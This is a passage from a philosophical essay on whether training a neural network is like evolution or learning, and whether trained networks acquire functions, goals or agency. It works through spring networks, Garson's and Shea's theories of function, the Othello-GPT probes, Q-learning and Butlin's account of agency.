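where *l* is the spring's natural length, *r* is the current distance between its two masses, *k* is its stiffness and γ is its resistance to creep. Take a spring with a stiffness of 10 and a natural length of 10, held at a length of 12. Its energy is ½*k*(*r* − *l*)², or 20. If its natural length creeps to 10.2, its energy falls to 16.2. The masses reduce the same energy by moving, but they do so much faster.

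If nobody disturbed the system, the springs would adjust only to the first arrangement it reached. Buckley and colleagues therefore scatter the masses from time to time. The masses settle again, usually somewhere else, and the springs adjust slightly to each arrangement. Each spring comes to reflect which distances between its two masses were common across the arrangements. This is associative learning, because the springs store relationships between parts. A bed of clay has no such links between its points, so a new imprint erases the old one.

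The effect was already known in artificial networks. A Hopfield network is a set of interconnected units that settles into patterns it has stored, and sometimes into blends it has not stored. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) explains that these blends are usually considered a memory defect, but that researchers later used them to find better solutions to problems. The researchers imposed the learning rule in that model, whereas in the spring model the rule is just how the material behaves.

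The first simulation tested memory in a system of 15 masses. The springs crept while the system rested in one arbitrary arrangement, and afterwards more than 98% of random starting positions led back to that arrangement. The second simulation repeatedly disturbed a system of 300 masses. This system also ended up returning to one or a few arrangements, but these were unusually good.

Buckley and colleagues tested each final arrangement in a copy of the original springs, because springs that have given way are bound to be less strained. They let the copy settle and measured its energy. In eight of ten runs, the result was more than three standard deviations from the average that the original system reached without creep, and the median was 3.4 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a result as good as the median would turn up about once in 3,000 tries.

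In other simulations, stiff springs that never gave way represented a problem, and weaker springs that did give way were added to help solve it. The weak springs guided the masses into a good arrangement, then relaxed until they exerted no force. This worked about as well, and better still on a version of MaxCut, the hard problem of dividing a network into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. On MaxCut, eight out of ten runs were more than four standard deviations from the average.

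The masses tend to settle into less strained arrangements from a wider range of starting positions, so the system visits these arrangements more often and the springs adjust to them more. The system also found arrangements better than any it had visited before. It could do this because good arrangements have some pairwise distances in common, and the springs can combine distances they recorded on separate visits. This depends on the problem having the right structure, and it worked here because both the problem and the springs' memory consisted of relationships between pairs.

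Buckley and colleagues argue that this is not selection, even though the arrangements the system visits most come to attract it more often, because neither the network, nor its parts, nor its connections survive or reproduce at different rates. Each spring also creeps in the direction of its own strain, without trying out random lengths. I think this describes the springs correctly, and it makes the way they change similar to gradient descent.

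However, the simulations are narrower evidence than the definition might suggest, because they compare creeping springs with the same springs without creep, not with other good search methods.

Whether a neural network passes this test depends on whether the training procedure or the network counts as the problem solver. Plain gradient descent fails, because running it a thousand times doesn't make the rule any better at finding low losses. The network may pass, because one that has trained on many photographs can usually learn to recognise a new animal from fewer examples than an untrained network needs. Buckley and colleagues cite gradient-trained networks as proof that learning can work without variation and selection at any level. The springs are meant to show that adaptation can arise without either selection or design, which these networks can't show because people designed them to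 learn.

*Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) extends the idea to living things. Gene-regulation networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems all have connections that can give way under stress. The paper suggests that natural selection may sometimes preserve adaptations that natural induction produced, rather than produce them itself. If so, even some biological adaptations would need a different explanation from the one given for the finches' beaks. So far this is only a possibility, and the spring simulations support it only indirectly.

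### Systems with something at stake

A spring network is no worse off if it settles into a high-energy arrangement. Low energy counts as success only because the researchers chose minimising energy as the problem. On the organisational account in philosophy of biology, and the related enactive account in cognitive science, a system like this doesn't adapt, because only systems that maintain themselves, and can fail to do so, can adapt.

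*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) applies this view to AI. It draws on the idea of *autopoiesis*, or self-manufacture, and on the work of the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A living cell makes the proteins and fats that form its membrane. The membrane keeps the cell's internal chemistry within the narrow range that the proteins need to fold into working shapes. Some of those proteins then run the metabolism that makes more proteins and fats. Each part depends on others that it helps to produce, an arrangement called organisational closure. A candle flame needs a constant supply of fuel, as a cell does, but it lacks organisational closure because it doesn't make its own wick.

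Besides manufacturing itself, a cell must act on its surroundings in ways that keep it alive, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. Di Paolo's 2005 article *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* similarly distinguishes adaptive systems from those that hold together under stress simply because they are robust. An adaptive system detects that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and changes course before it reaches them. This definition is stricter than Ashby's, because the system has to regulate itself and the limits have to be those of its own existence.

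Jaeger writes mainly about agency, but the argument clearly applies to adaptation too. A network's parameters are numbers in a file, which don't decay when the network answers wrongly or get repaired when it answers correctly. On this view, training adapts a network only in the sense that a tailor adapts a coat. Jaeger also predicts that algorithms will never match the general intelligence of living things, but that is a separate claim, because a machine could outperform people at every task without making any of its own parts.

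One can object that this settles the question by definition. If "adaptation" means regulating oneself in order to survive, a network with nothing at stake doesn't adapt, but that conclusion only reflects how some theorists use the word. Biologists also use it more widely. Viruses have no metabolism of their own and don't maintain themselves outside a cell, yet they have many adaptations in the historical sense. A worker honeybee's sting is also such an adaptation, but she usually dies after stinging a mammal, so it doesn't help to maintain her. Jaeger answers that self-sacrificing organisms act for the benefit of their offspring or relatives, which brings natural selection back into the account.

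Defenders of the organisational view can reply that their definition picks out a real difference. Sugar is good for a bacterium regardless of any observer's standards, because the bacterium falls apart without it, whereas a low loss is good for a network only by the standard of whoever chose the loss. I therefore think the view is best read as a claim about where standards of success come from, rather than about what the word "adaptation" means.

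To qualify, a machine would need to depend for its existence on some condition that its own activity helps maintain. It would also have to detect danger and respond in time. The robot vacuum cleaner comes close, but a flat battery doesn't destroy it, and its owner can recharge it a year later. A program that had to earn the money for its own computing or be deleted by its host would have more at stake. It still wouldn't make its own processors or electricity, so it would fail the stricter test of organisational closure.

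Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-manufacture, as some simulations already do. He doubts that the imitation would be alive, partly because computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell, the molecules that read the genes are products of those genes. He thinks a robot body wouldn't solve this problem if an ordinary computer controlled it. Someone who requires only regulation in the face of real danger could accept the self-funding program as adaptive, while Jaeger would not.

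### Lifetime learning, evolution or both

Ashby noticed that people use "adaptation" both for acquiring a mechanism and for using it. A species adapts by acquiring the ability to shiver, and an animal of that species later adapts to the cold by shivering. Learning has the same two stages, since a kitten first acquires a way of dealing with fires and then uses it. In machine learning, training builds the mechanism and running the trained network uses it. But living things acquire mechanisms both by evolving and by learning, and researchers disagree about whether training is more like evolution or learning.

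Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that gradient descent is more like evolution than like learning within a lifetime, the comparison that the name "machine learning" suggests. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, whereas training needs enormous amounts of data. Training a network on a new skill can also ruin an old one, which rarely happens to people. Buckman instead compares human learning to *in-context learning*, in which a language model picks up a task from the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. For example, a user might show a model three invented words with their meanings and then ask it to use them in a sentence. Evolution and pretraining are both slow and resource-intensive, and both produce something that can then learn quickly.

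Buckman also notes, as a reason to doubt the analogy, that large language models have more parameters than the human genome has letters. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much.

Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) explains how the size of the genome limits the way evolution can specify a brain. Much animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. But the genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons each one leads to. A full list would therefore take about 3.7 million billion bits, while the genome holds about 6 billion. The genome must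 instead encode compact rules for wiring a brain, a constraint Zador calls a genomic bottleneck. He concludes that training an artificial network has to achieve what evolution and lifetime learning together achieve in animals, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it sets every parameter directly. In this respect it is more like experience changing the connections of one brain than like evolution changing a genome. The comparison comes out differently for different features:

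| | Evolution | Lifetime learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The make-up of a population | One brain | One network |
| Starting point | Inherited genomes | A brain partly wired by genes | Mostly random parameters |
| Experience used | That of many generations | That of one lifetime | Far more text than one person meets |
| Where the result is stored | A compact genome | The brain's connections | The network's parameters |

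Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein, in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), give less weight to the distinction between evolution and learning. They describe evolution as a blind fitting process and argue that brains and artificial networks may learn in a similar way. With enough parameters and examples, a network can fit the world closely without discovering simple rules behind it. It can handle new cases that fall among the ones it has seen, but may do badly on cases far outside them. Their account explains why the products of evolution and training can look alike, but it doesn't show that the two processes work by the same mechanism, because a system can fit its surroundings closely with or without selection.

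Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, compares a single training run to development within a lifetime. Evolution corresponds to an outer loop of *meta-learning*, which changes the starting parameters and the learning rule between runs to improve the next run. Grimmer keeps the architecture (the layout of the network) fixed for simplicity, but the outer loop could also include a search over architectures.

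Grimmer uses this scheme to model the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours animals that learn useful skills quickly. Suppose young animals face three dangerous tasks. A slow learner survives them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and a quick learner with 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Both end up equally skilled, but the slow learner has a 27% chance of surviving all three tasks and the quick learner has a 36% chance. Evolution therefore favours good performance throughout learning, not just at the end. In Grimmer's model, the logarithms of the survival probabilities add up to a score for the whole training run, and the outer loop optimises for a higher score.

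Ordinary training only partly fits this scheme. Developers compare runs and change the settings, but they usually write the learning rule themselves and start each new network from random parameters. When they continue training an existing model, the new version starts with what the old one learned. Animals don't inherit their parents' learning in this way, so the new version resembles neither an offspring nor simply the same animal later in life.

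Grimmer classes a training run as development, but one run uses data on the scale of a lineage. Grimmer estimates that a line of people hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would hear about 730 billion words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on roughly 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), and later models have often trained on trillions. But the human lineage didn't store those words in its genes. At most, the words affected which people had children, and so which genes became more common.

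Buckman's comparison is therefore useful for predicting that pretraining will be slow and need a lot of data, and that a trained model may then learn quickly from its context. But the comparison rests on speed, data and forgetting, not on competition between variants, so it gives no reason to call a trained network's features adaptations in the historical sense, even if the network has absorbed as much experience as a long line of ancestors would.

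## Whether training gives the parts of a network functions

Researchers sometimes find parts of trained networks that do something recognisable. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Li and colleagues then trained small extra networks, called probes, to guess from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that marked a square's colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

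This activity has a causal role because it helps the network predict legal moves. That does not settle whether the activity is *for* tracking the board. If it is, it malfunctions whenever it marks a black square as white, just as a heart malfunctions when it fails to pump. If it only has a causal role, it has done something different but has not malfunctioned. Most philosophers who ask this about networks are interested in representation, because on *teleosemantic* theories what an internal state represents depends on its function.

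### Neural selection and neural construction

Even if gradient descent doesn't select among networks, it might select among the parts of one network. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, worked out what this would take in brains. People who read English have a brain area that responds to strings of letters that obey English spelling rules. Neuroscientists think its function is to recognise written words, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the area for that. Garson therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its "differential reproduction or its differential retention within a biological population". Retention matters because synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce, but some last longer than others.

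Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Kingsbury's rocks on the beach don't, so on Garson's view they have no functions. Garson accepts that this requirement also excludes Lewontin's two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth, which most biologists would say are under selection.

A thing can also last because of its effects without having a function. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a hose in a laboratory leaks a poisonous gas that knocks out every scientist who tries to fix the leak. The leak persists because of this effect, but nobody would say that the effect is its function. On Garson's view, the leak lacks a function because it didn't outlast any rival.

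Some synapses do outlast their rivals, a process called *neural selection*. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel covered one eye of newborn kittens for their first few months. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to both eyes, but in these kittens the vast majority responded only to the uncovered eye. Disuse can't be the whole explanation, because kittens raised in the dark, which used neither eye, kept largely normal responses to both. Connections from the open eye must have displaced those from the covered one, perhaps by using up a chemical that synapses need to survive.

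In *neural construction*, by contrast, activity builds up connections where the brain uses them. According to Hebb's rule, when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. No other connection has to get weaker. Garson imagines one pair of neurons whose connection strengthens because they fire together, and another pair whose connection weakens because they don't. If neither connection affects the other, they might as well be in different people's brains. Selection and construction both occur in brains, often at the same time, but Garson thinks that only selection creates new functions and that construction can at best amplify existing ones.

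Gradient descent is more like construction. In the toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, one step raised both parameters. The parameters affect each other, since *a* would have had a slope of zero if *b* had been zero. They may therefore belong to one population, because Garson allows cooperative interactions as well as competitive ones. But neither parameter lasted at the other's expense, and both would have remained even if they had contributed nothing. If we extend Garson's theory from biological populations to machines, ordinary training doesn't give a network's parts new functions.

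A rule that made the parts compete could change this. Some computer models of the brain hold the total strength of a neuron's incoming connections constant. Suppose the strengths are 4, 3 and 3, and learning raises the first to 6. Scaling the total back from 12 to 10 leaves 5, 2.5 and 2.5, so two connections weaken because the other one grew. If this continues until some connections disappear, there is differential retention.

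On Garson's theory, a behaviour can also have a function when the parts that produce it have none. He argues that when drug-taking crowds out a person's other behaviours, it acquires the function of releasing dopamine, the chemical through which it was reinforced. This holds even if every change in the synapses is construction. Similarly, reinforcement learning might give functions to some of a language model's ways of answering, because training favours them over others, without giving functions to the circuits that produce them.

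### Functions from feedback

Goldstein and Levinstein think training gives functions to a network's parts. They describe it as a form of artificial selection in which weights (the parameters on a network's connections) that reduce errors are more likely to be retained. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights is its contribution to lowering the loss. They concede that mutations are random whereas training moves weights toward lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters because, they say, both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

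"Retained" is the wrong word for gradient descent, which calculates the next set of weights rather than keeping the best of several. But their defence doesn't depend on selection, only on a process that shapes a system according to some standard of success.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gave an account of this kind in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, a system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so reliably in varied conditions and some process has stabilised this behaviour because of its consequences. Natural selection and learning from feedback are two such processes. The system's parts get their roles from how they help to produce the outcome.

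On this account, gradient descent differs from Hebb's rule because it responds to success. Gradient descent changes a parameter because of how that parameter affects the loss, whereas Hebb's rule strengthens a connection because the brain used it, whether or not the result was good. Garson's theory treats the two processes alike because neither requires competition.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a part has a function if its past effects explain why it is there, or only if they explain why it is there rather than a rival. Garson requires rivals because otherwise the leaking hose would have a function. A defender of feedback can instead exclude the hose because nothing compared the leak's effects with a standard and adjusted the leak accordingly. Training does compare a network's outputs with a standard and adjust the network accordingly. The hose therefore shows that functions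 need more than persistence, but not that they need selection.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that on some prominent theories, learning may be enough to give a system functions, and they ask which functions it would give a language model. Pretraining gives the model the function of predicting the next word, and success at this task depends only on the text. Many developers then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the language model to score well with the second model. The people ranking the answers are usually told to prefer truthful ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of making true statements, even if it often fails to do so.

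But raters can only reward what they *believe* to be true. If they all think that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, they will rank an answer that repeats this mistake above one that corrects it. The training history fits the function "say what the raters believe" at least as well as "say what is true".

### Functions from people's purposes

A network is also an artefact, and the functions of artefacts normally come from people's purposes. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, uses this to argue against Goldstein and Levinstein and against Coelho Mollo and Millière. It defines a system's "deployment function" as whatever people design, deploy or use the system to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict words.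 A part's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

Engineers usually don't know what the parts of a trained network do, so Hurshman (2024) concluded that these parts can't get functions from anyone's intentions. The conference paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans wanted durable concrete but didn't know about the plates. On this account, the minerals had the function of forming plates, because that is how they helped make the concrete durable.

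The paper's main argument is that deployment functions suit what researchers are trying to find out. People who study the insides of networks usually want to predict failures or improve performance on present tasks, so what a part contributes now matters more to them than what training once rewarded. That is true of much of this research, but the account has odd results. If a company switches a model from translating contracts to filtering spam, the functions of the model's parts may change even if its weights stay the same. Present use also can't explain why a part exists, which is what Tim Caro wanted to know about zebra stripes. Garson thinks that a single science can use more than one concept of function, and research on networks probably needs more than one.

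Malfunction is also harder to explain than the paper suggests. If a part has a function because it contributes something, a broken part that contributes nothing seems to have lost its function. The paper answers that a broken part fails to make its "characteristic contribution". We can tell what is characteristic of a heart by looking at other hearts, but a circuit found in only one network has to be compared with how it worked before, so its function again depends partly on history.

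Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, tries to cover evolved and intended functions with one definition. For a thing to have a function, the explanation of its origin must set a norm that it have certain effects and thereby help its originators reach states they tend towards. A homing pigeon, for example, tends towards home wherever it is released. The originators of a network's parts could be the developers, in which case the parts would serve human purposes. They could also include the training program, which steers towards low loss from many starting points. The definition doesn't seem to settle which of these matters.

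### Small balls, green balls and flies

Even if training does give a part some function, there is still the problem of saying which one. Elliott Sober described a toy that helps with this, a tube divided into levels by discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. The tube contains balls of several sizes, and only the smallest are green. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. According to Sober, there was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size determined which balls got through.

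The noise a heart makes is not its function, but the distinction between functions and side effects doesn't settle every case. A frog will snap at flies and also at other small dark things that move past, so its detector's function could be to register flies or to register small dark moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, describes Jerry Fodor's version of the problem. If all the flies in a place, and nothing else there, are small, dark, flying things, the two functions look the same from a biological point of view.

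Sober's test doesn't separate the two properties because both made a difference, unlike the colour of the balls. The fly's size and darkness set off the snap, and the fly was nourishing. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander, writing about toads, chose "small, dark, moving" objects as what the toad's perceptual state represents, because these reliably cause it. In the conference paper's own example, a frog's detector represents flies.

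A gradient is a good way to distinguish parameters that reduce the loss from those that merely change along with them, because it gives the effect of each parameter on the loss with all the others held fixed. If the toy network had a third parameter, *c*, that affected nothing, its slope would be zero and gradient descent would not change it. With evolution strategies, the best variant in a small batch might happen to have a higher *c*, so *c* would rise along with the parameters that actually helped, just as the green balls came down with the small ones. These accidental changes mostly cancel out over many variants, but gradient descent avoids them at every step.

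However, the slopes at the end of training don't reliably show whether a parameter has a function. A useless parameter has a slope of zero, but so does one that is already at its best value, as *x* was at 3. Only the record of earlier steps shows which one training shaped.

None of this solves the frog's problem, because a slope measures the effect of a parameter, not the effect of a property of the things in the training data. Suppose a very simple network has to output 1 for zebras and 0 for tigers. It multiplies *u* by 1 if the animal is black and white, multiplies *v* by 1 if there is grass behind it, and adds the results. A feature that is absent counts as 0. In the training pictures, every zebra is black and white and stands on grass, while every tiger is orange and lies on bare ground. The loss is the squared error, and both parameters start at zero:

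| Steps on a zebra picture | *u* (coat) | *v* (grass) | Output | Slope for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.72 |

With a step size of 0.1, the two parameters stay equal and approach 0.5. The trained network gets every training picture right, but it outputs only 0.5 for a zebra standing on tarmac. The gradient was the same for both parameters because the coat and the grass always appeared together in the training pictures.

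If the developers add some pictures of zebras on tarmac, only *u* = 1 and *v* = 0 fits all of the pictures, and training moves towards those values. The extra data narrowed the choice, and would have done the same for evolution strategies, which would have scored their variants on the same pictures. The larger problem remains, because the data still don't show whether *u* is for detecting zebras or black-and-white things. A picture of a chessboard labelled "not a zebra" would help with that, but no finite set of pictures rules out every alternative.

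People's purposes are more specific than training data. If developers want the network to find zebras, finding zebras is its deployment function, whatever the training pictures had in common. But a part inherits its function only from what it contributes, and *u* contributes by responding to black-and-white coats. The developers' purpose therefore does not determine what *u* represents.

### Three networks with the same weights

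Three versions of the Othello network could have the same weights but different origins. Evolution strategies might produce one, gradient descent another, and a random number generator the third, by a very unlikely chance. All three would give the same output for every input, and probes would read the same board from each. Do their board-tracking parts have the function of tracking the board?

| Source of functions | Evolution strategies | Gradient descent | Chance |
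|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (Garson's theory, extended to machines) | Arguably | No | No |
| Learning from feedback (Shea) | Yes | Yes | No |
| People's purposes (the conference paper) | Yes, if people use it to predict moves | Yes, if people use it to predict moves | Yes, if people use it to predict moves |
| Causal role | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Garson's theory, it is uncertain whether training with evolution strategies gives the parts of a network functions, because the method blends competing variants instead of retaining the winners. Evolution strategies count as learning from feedback if that term is read broadly, since the variants' scores shape the weights.

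The third network resembles Swampman, from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson in which an accident in a swamp creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of Davidson. Capraru accepts that Swampman's traits have no functions, because nothing in their origin sets a norm for them. On Shea's account, too, the chance network has no functions at first, but it could acquire some through further training.

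Identical parts can differ in function because function, like some other ordinary concepts, depends on history. A mountain is volcanic because of how it formed, and an identical heap of rock that formed differently would not be. This may seem strange, but a more serious objection is that the difference in function doesn't help predict what any of the three networks will do next, since their weights already determine that. The difference does matter for other questions, such as what a second run of each process would produce. If the developers ran gradient descent again from a new starting point, it would probably produce something that tracks the board, whereas another run of the random number generator almost certainly would not.

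### Similar parts and different histories

Researchers who find similar parts in networks and brains often infer that those parts have similar histories. Yamins and colleagues (2014) trained a network to sort pictures of objects into categories, then compared its activity with recordings from monkeys' brains. Activity in the network's top layer predicted about 48.5% of the variance in the activity of individual neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area involved in recognising objects. Other models predicted about half as much. Yamins and colleagues suggested that evolution and development had selected this brain area for performance on similar tasks.

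In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko warns against making this inference too freely. Suppose a scientist who has never seen a light bulb notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain how. Both warm up when connected to electricity, so their behaviour correlates. But the radiator is a bad model, because the bulb is designed to give light and heats up only as a side effect. Similarly, people can play chess, but evolution didn't shape brains for it, so a program built only to play chess probably works differently from a human player.

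A task can also be too narrow. Telling zebras from tigers was surely useful to our ancestors, but their brains didn't adapt to that task separately from the rest of vision. A network trained only on zebras and tigers may rely on black-and-white coloring, which is no use to an animal that must also tell zebras from everything else. The pictures that Yamins and colleagues used were more varied, but they showed objects against unrelated backgrounds, which is not how animals normally see them.

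Correlations are weak evidence against these worries, because a system can correlate with a computation it doesn't perform. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to a microprocessor running video games. They found transistors that seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*, although nobody had designed any transistor for that game.

Elber-Dorozko doesn't think that two systems with different histories must work differently. The three Othello networks would work the same way, though their histories differ. A system's history is evidence about how it probably works. Researchers have successfully modelled some brain systems as solutions to a single task, such as the circuit that some birds use to locate sounds by the difference in arrival time between their two ears.

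The same caution applies to the parts of a network. Othello-GPT trained only on Othello, so it is reasonable to think that training shaped some of its parts to track the board. A large language model may also be able to follow a game of Othello, but it trained mostly on other things. If researchers found activity in it that tracked the board, that activity might be a by-product of more general machinery for keeping track of what a text describes.

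## Whether a trained system has goals and interests of its own

A heart has a function but no goal, since it isn't trying to keep its owner alive. So even if training gives the parts of a network functions, the whole network may not aim at anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats functions and goals as two kinds of standard by which an activity can succeed or fail. Neither applies to a glacier, because no movement would count as wrong for it. A heart can fail at its function of pumping, but when an animal fails at the goal of finding food, the failure belongs to the whole animal, which is an agent.

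According to Butlin, all agents have goals and nothing else does, so to find out which trained systems have goals, we need to know which are agents. He means a minimal kind of agency, which doesn't require plans, emotions or reflection on one's own motives.

### Learning to eat red pellets

Butlin starts from the work of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. On Dretske's theory, a type of output counts as action if three things are true:

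1. The system has internal states of some kind that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce that type of output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring, finds it tasty, and over time forms a connection between that visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would rarely have brought food and the connection would not have formed. Dretske concluded that the state comes to represent red pellets, so that being in it amounts to thinking they are there, and that the bird's pecking is therefore an action.

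The conditions exclude thermostats, which respond to temperature without having learned to. They also exclude the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement, partly because thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. Dretske thought the requirement made genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This view is hard to accept now that people build networks which then learn.

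Butlin's own objection is that the conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to give "panda" a high probability. Gradient descent built the link between the pattern and that output because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. It has a function, classifying pictures, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

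Someone could accept this result and call AlexNet a very simple agent. Butlin appeals to usage: researchers call systems trained by reinforcement learning "agents", but nobody calls a spam filter one. Usage alone is weak support, and *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that using the word assumes what researchers ought to be investigating. It recommends the neutral term "policy" instead. Butlin's case therefore depends on finding a relevant difference in how the two kinds of system learn.

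### Credit for earlier steps

In supervised learning, a system's output has no effect on which input it receives next. If AlexNet labels a panda as a refrigerator, the next picture is the same as if it had answered correctly. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation that depends partly on what the system did. To do well, the system has to learn how to reach situations where rewards are available.

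A method called Q-learning shows how this can happen. The system keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it calculates the error in that estimate:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the system has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The system then changes *Q*(*s*, *a*) by a fraction of the error, and this fraction is called the step size. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues combined this method with a deep network. The resulting system, DQN, reached human-level performance on Atari games, using the pixels on the screen as its inputs and the score as its reward.

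In a much simpler hypothetical game, taking a key earns nothing but lets the player open a door, which earns 10 points and ends the game. The player can instead take a coin, which earns 4 points and also ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.5, all the estimates start at zero, and the system tries both routes once per round.

In the first round, taking the key produces no error, because there is no reward and the estimate for opening the door is still zero. Opening the door then produces an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. In the second round, the error for taking the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25.

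| Rounds played | Take the key | Open the door | Take the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 3.5 |
| Many | 9 | 10 | 4 |

After two rounds the coin still has a higher estimate than the key, but after three the key's is higher. A system that chooses the action with the highest estimate will now take the key, although taking it has never earned a point. It takes the key because keys lead to doors. Butlin calls outputs like this *instrumental*.

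He amends Dretske's theory accordingly, so that a system is an agent if and only if it selects some of its outputs in response to inputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs and serves to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

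Monte Carlo control qualifies as well as Q-learning. The system plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation. It doesn't record which situations its actions led to, but actions that lead to good situations get higher averages, and Butlin counts that as sensitivity to instrumental value. A system that only has to find the best of several slot machines doesn't generally qualify, because pulling a lever doesn't change the machines. A planner that searches a map supplied by its programmer doesn't either, because it hasn't learned anything.

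### Copies, frozen systems and the language models of 2022

Suppose someone records what the trained key-taker does in every situation, then trains a second network by supervised learning to do the same. The second network also takes the key, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. Its training only compared its outputs with the recorded ones, and would have worked just as well if the recorded moves had been pointless. The door helps to explain the second network's behaviour only because it helped to produce the recordings.

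Engineers often stop training a system once it is good enough. Butlin thinks that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after training stops, because his criterion concerns how its outputs came about rather than whether it can still learn. By the same reasoning, a system with random starting parameters is not yet an agent. It becomes one gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

Butlin also considered language models of the time, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which had learned to predict the next word. During pretraining, the text continued the same way whatever GPT-3 predicted, so its outputs didn't affect its inputs. When people use such a model to write, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. But pretraining never favoured a word for what it would make possible later, so Butlin concluded that these models were not agents.

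He did think their skill at prediction could contribute to agency. A chatbot that can predict how a user would reply to different messages could choose its messages as a means to an end, provided it could also evaluate the conversations that would follow and use those evaluations to choose.

### Language models trained on long tasks

Reinforcement learning now plays a larger part in training language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems in which a language model acts as the policy and uses feedback from an environment to choose its actions. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from narrow environments with fixed rewards towards training that includes planning and multi-step decisions. For example, a model might read a bug report, open some files, run tests, edit the code and run the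 tests again before a checker scores the result.

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) gives the usual objective as

*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)],

where θ is the model's parameters, *x* is a prompt and *y* is the whole sequence of words the model produces in response. *R* is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives only after the sequence is complete, and E means the average over prompts and responses.

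Whether this training is sensitive to instrumental value depends partly on what counts as one action. If a whole answer is one action, the problem resembles the slot machines, because the answer brings one reward and the next prompt doesn't depend on it. If each word is an action, the training is more like Monte Carlo control, because each word becomes part of the next input and shares in the credit for the final reward. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system, which suggests that an answer the model writes in one go counts as one action.

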